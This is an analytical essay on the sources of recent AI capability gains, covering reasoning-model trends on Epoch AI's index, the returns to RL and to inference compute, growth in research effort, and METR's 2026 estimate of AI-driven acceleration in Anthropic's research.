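Epoch AI's figures of 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others mainly compare later models with earlier ones, so the difference may not be due to reasoning training alone. For simplicity, Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model, and all but seven earlier models as non-reasoning models. The two trend lines overlap for less than six months, so anything else that improved models in 2025 or 2026 also makes the reasoning line steeper.

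Companies also moved their best work to reasoning models. For GPT-5, OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Reasoning models that get the best data, the most engineers and most of the compute will improve faster even if RL contributes only part of the gain. Nobody knows how good non-reasoning models would be by now with the same effort.

Including the stall after GPT-4 widens the gap further, because ordinary models improved by about 11 points a year once it ended. The record rose by 13 to 14 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Based on these dates, reasoning models improved only 2 or 3 points a year faster than ordinary models had just before them, and most of their advantage came from the initial jump.

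This comparison also has weaknesses, because the figure for ordinary models covers only ten months and some of the later ordinary models may have been trained on reasoning models' answers. But it casts doubt on the claim that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast.

### Better training or longer answers

A reasoning model has had more RL than an ordinary model and also writes much longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, so Epoch AI compared both settings with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to estimate the two effects separately. It concluded that training and longer answers each contributed about half of the gain.

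Even without extended reasoning, however, the newer model's answers were two to three times as long as the older one's, so the comparison didn't hold length fixed. Toby Ord corrected for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of answer length, found a straight line, and extended it to the length of the older model's answers. The gap between the two models at that length is the gain from training alone, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers. The figures below are percentage points.

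| Test | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The analysis covers one pair of models on three tests, and Ord assumes that Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic improved the underlying model in other ways, RL's share would be even smaller.

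Most of the improvement needed both RL and longer answers, so it makes little sense to credit one of them with 82% of it. Longer answers helped because RL had taught the model to use them. GPT-4o, which lacked that training, gained very little from 64 attempts. The split is useful mainly for understanding costs, because a company pays for RL once but pays for longer answers each time somebody uses the model.

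Part of the gain might also come from brute force, meaning more attempts at each problem. This can raise a score steadily on a logarithmic chart even if the model doesn't reason any better. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that OpenAI's charts can't rule this out for o1, though it guesses that o1 does better than brute force. Brute force does work when something can pick out the right answer. A version of o1 trained further for programming scored 213 points at an international olympiad with 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

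*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that inference scaling should cover only gains that come from spending more relative to the cost of human labour on the same task. Suppose a model spends $1 on a task that would cost $100 in human labour, and its successor spends $10 on a task that would cost $1,000. The successor uses ten times the compute, but only because the task is bigger. This is a good objection to reading growth in METR's time horizon as inference scaling. It has less force against Ord's three tests, where the questions stayed the same.

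A developer can also save the correct long answers and train the next model on them, as DeepSeek did with its 600,000 solutions. The new model may then reach the same result in fewer steps, which would reduce the computation needed each time it is used. How much of the gain remains probably varies by task.

### What more RL compute buys

OpenAI's first charts for o1 showed AIME scores rising with both RL compute and inference compute. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compared the slopes. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute. The RL slope is roughly half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more RL compute.

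OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and Ord finds that o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score. This fits the pattern that a tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

Poor returns didn't matter much at first because RL used so little compute. The table shows how total compute rises as RL compute grows, with pre-training compute set at 1.

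| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |

The first two steps add relatively little to total training compute, but the third adds a lot. Ord uses the first two rows to illustrate o1 and o3, and a chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. He estimates that RL compute had grown about a millionfold by November 2025, which at most doubled total training compute. Another millionfold increase would require a million times the total compute, which is not feasible. He expected one or two more jumps from scaling RL 10 or 100 times, and then no more easy gains.

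Once RL makes up most of training compute, RL compute can't keep growing faster than the total, which has been growing about 5x a year. If RL compute had been growing 100x a year until then, its contribution to the yearly gain would fall by about two-thirds, since ln 5 is about 35% of ln 100.

This reasoning about compute is sound if methods stay the same, but better environments or a more efficient RL procedure could produce larger gains from the same compute. Ord's evidence also comes almost entirely from OpenAI, and his slopes for RL come from a mathematics contest. He notes that companies often keep such training curves confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the slopes still hold.

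### Whether the faster pace can last

A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, applies the same argument to the time horizon. It predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, when RL becomes a large part of training costs, and that the doubling time will return from about three and a half months to seven. After two years at the faster pace, horizons would be about ten times as long as on the old trend, a lasting lead of roughly two years. One commenter thought that the 80% horizon had already returned to its old growth rate after o3. Others noted that the 50% horizon showed no such change, and there are too few models to tell whether growth has slowed.

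The ECI is a better test because it could still measure the strongest models in September 2026. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the scores of reasoning models released up to June 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, scored 166 points. Extending the trend to that date gives 165.3, with a 90% range of 162 to 171.

GPT-5.2 Pro held the record in December 2025 with 155 points. If the record had then risen at the pace before April 2024, 8.3 points a year, it would have been about 161 when Astra appeared. The index shifts by about a point between editions, which is too little to explain the difference between 161 and Astra's actual score.

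So the slowdown hadn't started 14 months after Grok 4. This is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that progress slows as soon as RL compute rivals pre-training compute. It doesn't refute Ord, who thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were still somewhat behind xAI and had another jump or two to come.

RL compute alone, though, probably did not keep the trend going. By Ord's rule, using 100 times more RL compute helps about as much as making answers ten times as long, which adds 2 to 3 ECI points at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate. The record ECI score rose 16 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra. Unless RL has become far more productive than it was in 2025, most of that rise must have come from longer answers, better environments, larger pre-trained models or more efficient methods. The ECI can keep rising at the same rate while the causes change, so a steady trend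 is weak evidence of how hard the next year's gains will be to achieve.

### Whether reasoning training explains the break

Epoch AI's best estimate puts the break five months before o1-preview, although a jump in scores in September 2024 could have made that estimate too early. Between April and October 2024, the record among ordinary (non-reasoning) models rose from 127.6 to 134.3 points, about 2 points more than the old trend would have given. By November 2025, the overall record in the same edition of the index was about 12 points above the old trend, so roughly a sixth of that excess had already appeared in ordinary models within those six months. Reasoning training can't have caused this part, unless companies were already using similar RL on their ordinary models without saying so.

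The rest fits the date well. The first jump, of 6 to 8 points, equals about one year of the extra progress. By September 2026 the record was about 18 points above the old trend, so the jump accounts for little more than a third of that gap. Continued work on reasoning models probably explains much of the remainder, but the ECI doesn't measure its effect separately from the companies' other improvements.

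Each round of RL in R1's training improved mostly what it rewarded. Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage, and their results are the clearest evidence of how widely the gains from RL spread. The first round, on mathematics, programming and logic, raised the model's AIME score from 59% to 74%, while its score on Arena-Hard, where another model judges the quality of general answers, fell from 77% to 73%. The last round added rewards for helpfulness and raised the Arena-Hard score from 76% to 92%, but the AIME score by less than two points. The first round did have some wider benefit, as it also raised the score on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, from 74% to 84%.

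The same pattern appears in other models. OpenAI's testers strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML V2 also fits this pattern if developers have not trained their models on anything similar.

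## More researchers, more money, and AI that helps with research

Developing reasoning models took researchers with the idea, chips to test it on and investors to pay for both. Because research effort helped produce the other causes of capability growth, its contribution can't simply be added to theirs. If extra staff at OpenAI led to o1, for example, their effect is already counted in o1's gain. But a surge of effort might explain why several advances arrived close together in 2024. Since 2025, AI systems have also done some of the research work.

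### Staff, money and experiments

AI companies published little about their staff or budgets before ChatGPT. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and reportedly another $10 billion in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release. Staff numbers at leading companies then grew 2–3x a year up to 2025, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI's staff grew only about 1.6x a year on average between 2019 and 2025, so its hiring probably sped up. If its staff doubled every year from 2022 to 2025, it must have grown only about 1.3x a year in the three years before.

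Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It had 3,000 staff by the end of 2025, as Shibu reported in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (2025). Staff totals include salespeople and lawyers, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. OpenAI used most of its research and development compute in 2024 for work other than final training runs, and Cunningham and colleagues cite similar shares for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. They also cite growth of about 3.3x a year in the total computing power of AI chips. No company publishes how much compute its experiments use each year, so the surge in chip sales in 2023 is the best sign that compute for experiments grew unusually fast around then.

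Revenue across the industry has grown about 3x a year. Anthropic is the main exception. Its revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81x in the first three months of 2026, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* But investors still fund most of these companies' spending, so revenue is a poor guide to research budgets.

### Why growing effort may only sustain the pace

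More research doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model by Charles Jones, which one can write as:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort. The exponent λ sets how much faster progress becomes when effort increases, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

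If both exponents are 1, the growth rate of efficiency is effort (R) divided by efficiency (A). When both triple in a year, the ratio stays the same, so tripling effort every year only keeps efficiency growing at 3x a year. If effort stopped growing, efficiency growth would slow from 3x a year to about 1.7x after one year and 1.4x after two.

In the long run, the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency equals λ/β times that of effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this ratio at about 1, because efficiency and effort both seem to have grown roughly 3x a year. The estimate is rough, but the general pattern also appears in other industries, such as farming and semiconductors, where companies have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of improvement.

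AI shows some signs of the same thing. Cunningham and colleagues say that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5x a year, close to the 2.7x that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012–2023, although research on algorithms now uses far more people and chips. This comparison leaves out improvements that help only with larger models or harder tasks, so it may understate what the extra effort has achieved.

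### What the hiring surge could add

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort as an average of the growth in staff and compute, weighted by how much companies spend on each. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If staff growth rose from 1.3x to 2.5x a year and compute for experiments kept growing at the same rate, growth in total effort would rise by a factor of only about 1.24, for example from 3x to 3.7x a year.

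With λ/β at 1, that would eventually add 0.9 to 1.4 ECI points a year, depending on k, which is between an eighth and a fifth of the extra 7.2 points a year after April 2024. To account for all 7.2 points, effort would have had to go from growing 3x a year to 9x or 18x. Hiring would contribute about twice as much if efficiency has been growing 10x a year, the guess in the essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, because each unit of effort would then have achieved more.

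The surge in chip sales could have had a larger effect for a short time. If it gave researchers twice as much compute for experiments as the old trend would have, then in the same model it would have added 2.6 to 4.2 points a year at first, but only 0.6 to 1.0 points a year once the easier discoveries had been made.

The timing of the 2024 results fits reasonably well, because companies needed time to turn the money they raised after ChatGPT into staff, chips and finished experiments. Extra effort probably contributed to the speed-up, but it was too small to explain most of it unless the new researchers happened to find something unusually valuable. Reasoning training may be such a find. If so, that discovery explains the faster pace, and the extra effort explains only why it came in 2024 instead of a year or two later.

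### When models began to help

AI assistance cannot explain any change before 2025. In April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo had a time horizon of under seven minutes, so a researcher could use it to write a short function or explain an error message, but not to run an experiment.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives more direct evidence. The amount of code each engineer added to the company's software stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and increased faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

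Models did help in another way before 2025, by rating web pages and writing training text. But those gains are part of the effect of better data, and researchers still had to design and run the work.

Even in 2025 the benefits were uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment by METR in which early-2025 AI tools made experienced software developers slower. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, and Shibu reports that they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work, mainly the tedious parts. By April 2026 the models were more useful. Anthropic compared its researchers' choices at decision points in AI research with its models' choices, and Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

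### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed study of how much AI speeds up AI research appeared on 5 November 2026. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October to see whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any speedup came from AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says METR also saw records of training compute, pre-training and RL efficiency, staff numbers, and the company's spending on running its own AI agents.

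METR estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

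METR is confident that the growth of training compute did not speed up, so everything else must have sped up by much more than the overall 1.9 times. The earlier pace on AECI was about 15.5 points a year, so the new one would be about 29. If compute grows 5x a year and adds 6.4 to 10.5 points a year in both periods, as on the public index, the contribution from everything else rose from 5–9 points a year to 19–23, or by a factor of 2.5 to 3.8. METR had expected any large acceleration to require a remarkable increase in other inputs, according to the German translation of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

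METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but calls this estimate very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The models mostly assist Anthropic's researchers and do little research entirely on their own. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a similar view from Dario Amodei, who wrote on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may soon be able to.

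Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* why METR favours AI over more ordinary causes of the acceleration. A hiring spree, new data or a single breakthrough could have started it, but none of them explains why it has lasted. This is a reasonable argument against a one-time gain, although a year is a short period and companies can make several breakthroughs in a row.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions.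 He wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

### Earlier estimates from Anthropic

Anthropic's own figures had been rising for months. The September system card (a document that describes a model's capabilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times, according to thezvi. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

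These estimates use largely the same scores, so they don't independently confirm one another. But adding newer models has made the measured trend steeper, which would be unlikely if the acceleration had ended after a single jump.

In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its risk report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Whether the factor has reached 2 matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI compresses two years of progress into one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had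 already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to tell whether progress is slightly more or slightly less than twice as fast as before. Whether the speed-up extends beyond Anthropic's scores matters more for explaining it.

### Why the figure for Anthropic may be too high

According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when all developers' models are included. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic underestimated its earlier models, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

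Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 142.5 on the public ECI, while GPT-5, released a month earlier, scored 150. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier by adopting methods that others already use. Closing that 7.5-point gap within a year would account for about half of the extra 14 points on AECI, if the two scales are similar.

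METR says that Anthropic's progress during the baseline period, 2023–2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. AECI consists of tasks that are easy to grade, and METR warns that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

Errors could also go the other way. METR notes that some growth rates have increased recently and that AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

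Public models show little sign of a new acceleration. In September 2026, Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the public trends had not changed. GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that view, since it scored within a point of the trend Epoch AI had fitted to earlier reasoning models. thezvi accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step at Mythos and otherwise no change, but argues that the unreleased models rule out that reading.

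Both observations can be true, because Anthropic's latest models may be improving faster than any the public can use. The public trend would then steepen when Anthropic releases them. If it doesn't, catching up or a peculiarity of AECI would explain the observations better than a general acceleration.

### The jump at Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to separate AI's help from ordinary research. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, scored about 153 points and Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, scored about 161. At the old pace, that eight-point gain would have taken six months.

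The measured acceleration depends on where the new trend starts. If it starts at Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it starts at Opus 4.6, the pace rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The larger figure mostly reflects a big gain over a very short time, so that pace is unlikely to continue.

Anthropic attributed the gains in Mythos Preview to human research, not to help from AI. The two can be hard to separate, because a researcher may test a good idea sooner when Claude writes the code. But Anthropic, unlike outsiders, knows which changes improved the model and who proposed them.

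If Anthropic is right, the jump accounts for a large part of the year's acceleration. At the old pace, scores would have risen 2.6 points in those two months, so Mythos Preview added about 5.4 points beyond that. That is nearly two-fifths of the extra 14 points for the year that METR's estimate implies. One therefore can't credit AI with 80% of Anthropic's gains over the whole year. This is consistent with METR's 80%, which applies only to the acceleration as of October 2026.

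### Why personal gains exceed overall progress

Researchers report much larger benefits from AI than the benchmark trends show. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 times with Mythos Preview. The Indian Express reported that in informal polls on the company's Slack in October 2026, users of its best internal model estimated on average that they were 12 times as productive, double their estimate with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

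METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees answered them with little thought. METR (2026) had already criticised a similar survey in a May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and cited its earlier research showing that people are bad at judging how much they gain from AI.

Counts of code avoid this problem but have others. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several economic models to estimate how much Anthropic's eightfold increase in code raises a researcher's total output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, output more than doubles in all of the models. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and AI-written code is often longer than it needs to be.

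Even an accurate figure for one person would exaggerate the effect on the whole company. Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's week and AI makes it 12 times as fast. The other half, spent choosing questions, interpreting results and waiting for experiments, takes as long as before. The week's work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54 weeks, so the researcher gets through it only about 1.8 times as fast.

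Experiments are a further limit, because researchers who think faster still share the same chips. If staff make up a third of research effort, making every researcher 12 times as productive multiplies total effort by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. Faster research also doesn't speed up the progress that comes directly from larger training runs.

The table combines these limits, starting from 15.5 points a year. Compute accounts for 10.5 of those points if k is 6.5, or 6.4 if k is 4. The rest is assumed to speed up in proportion to research effort.

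| True gain per researcher | Total research effort | Overall pace, k = 6.5 | Overall pace, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 1.6x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 12x | 2.3x | 1.4x | 1.8x |

These are the effects at the start. They would shrink as ideas became harder to find, unless the models kept getting more useful.

A fourfold gain per researcher is consistent with the prediction of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who, according to thezvi, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's estimate is harder to match. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, it adds about 0.7. On this arithmetic, adding that much requires both the lower value of k and a true gain close to the 12 times that employees reported, a figure METR itself does not trust.

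AI might achieve more than the table allows for. It could help researchers choose better experiments, so that they learn more from each chip, or improve the software so that the chips run faster. Staff may also matter more than their share of the costs suggests. The redacted evidence may settle some of this, but the public evidence for the 80% figure is weaker than the public evidence that Anthropic's scores have been rising faster.

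### Whether the feedback sustains itself

If better models speed up research, the next models arrive sooner and speed it up further. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any further growth in staff or compute. They multiply three quantities:

return on research effort × gain in effort per ECI point × k > 1

The return on research effort is the ratio λ/β, which they put at 1. With k at 6.5, each additional ECI point must raise research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

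Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with recent experience. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. They consider even that figure too high, because it relies on self-reports from Anthropic's staff and covers only part of the research process. They conclude that progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but that the feedback is probably getting stronger.

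Their conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. With k at 4, the threshold rises to 25% per point. If efficiency has been growing 10x a year instead of 3x, the return on research is about twice as high. In that case, with k at 6.5, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9%. The calculation is more useful for showing what companies should measure than for ruling out a self-sustaining acceleration. It also has little bearing on METR's result, since AI can double the pace of research even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself.

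There is less evidence from other companies. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that its researchers rely on AI far more than before, but OpenAI did not give the starting share. The growth would be a major change in how the company does research if the share rose from 0.1% to 10%, but not if it rose from 0.001% to 0.1%.

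METR found no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new ideas would halt Anthropic's progress within 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding because its view of these limits changed several times during the assessment.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a less obvious limit, which arises because AI helps most where a computer can quickly check the result, such as in making software run faster. Suppose training has two steps, each using half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step 10 times as efficient cuts total compute to 55% of the original amount. Making it 10 times as efficient again cuts the total only to 50.5%. Research would then speed up for a while and slow down again, even though the models doing it kept improving.
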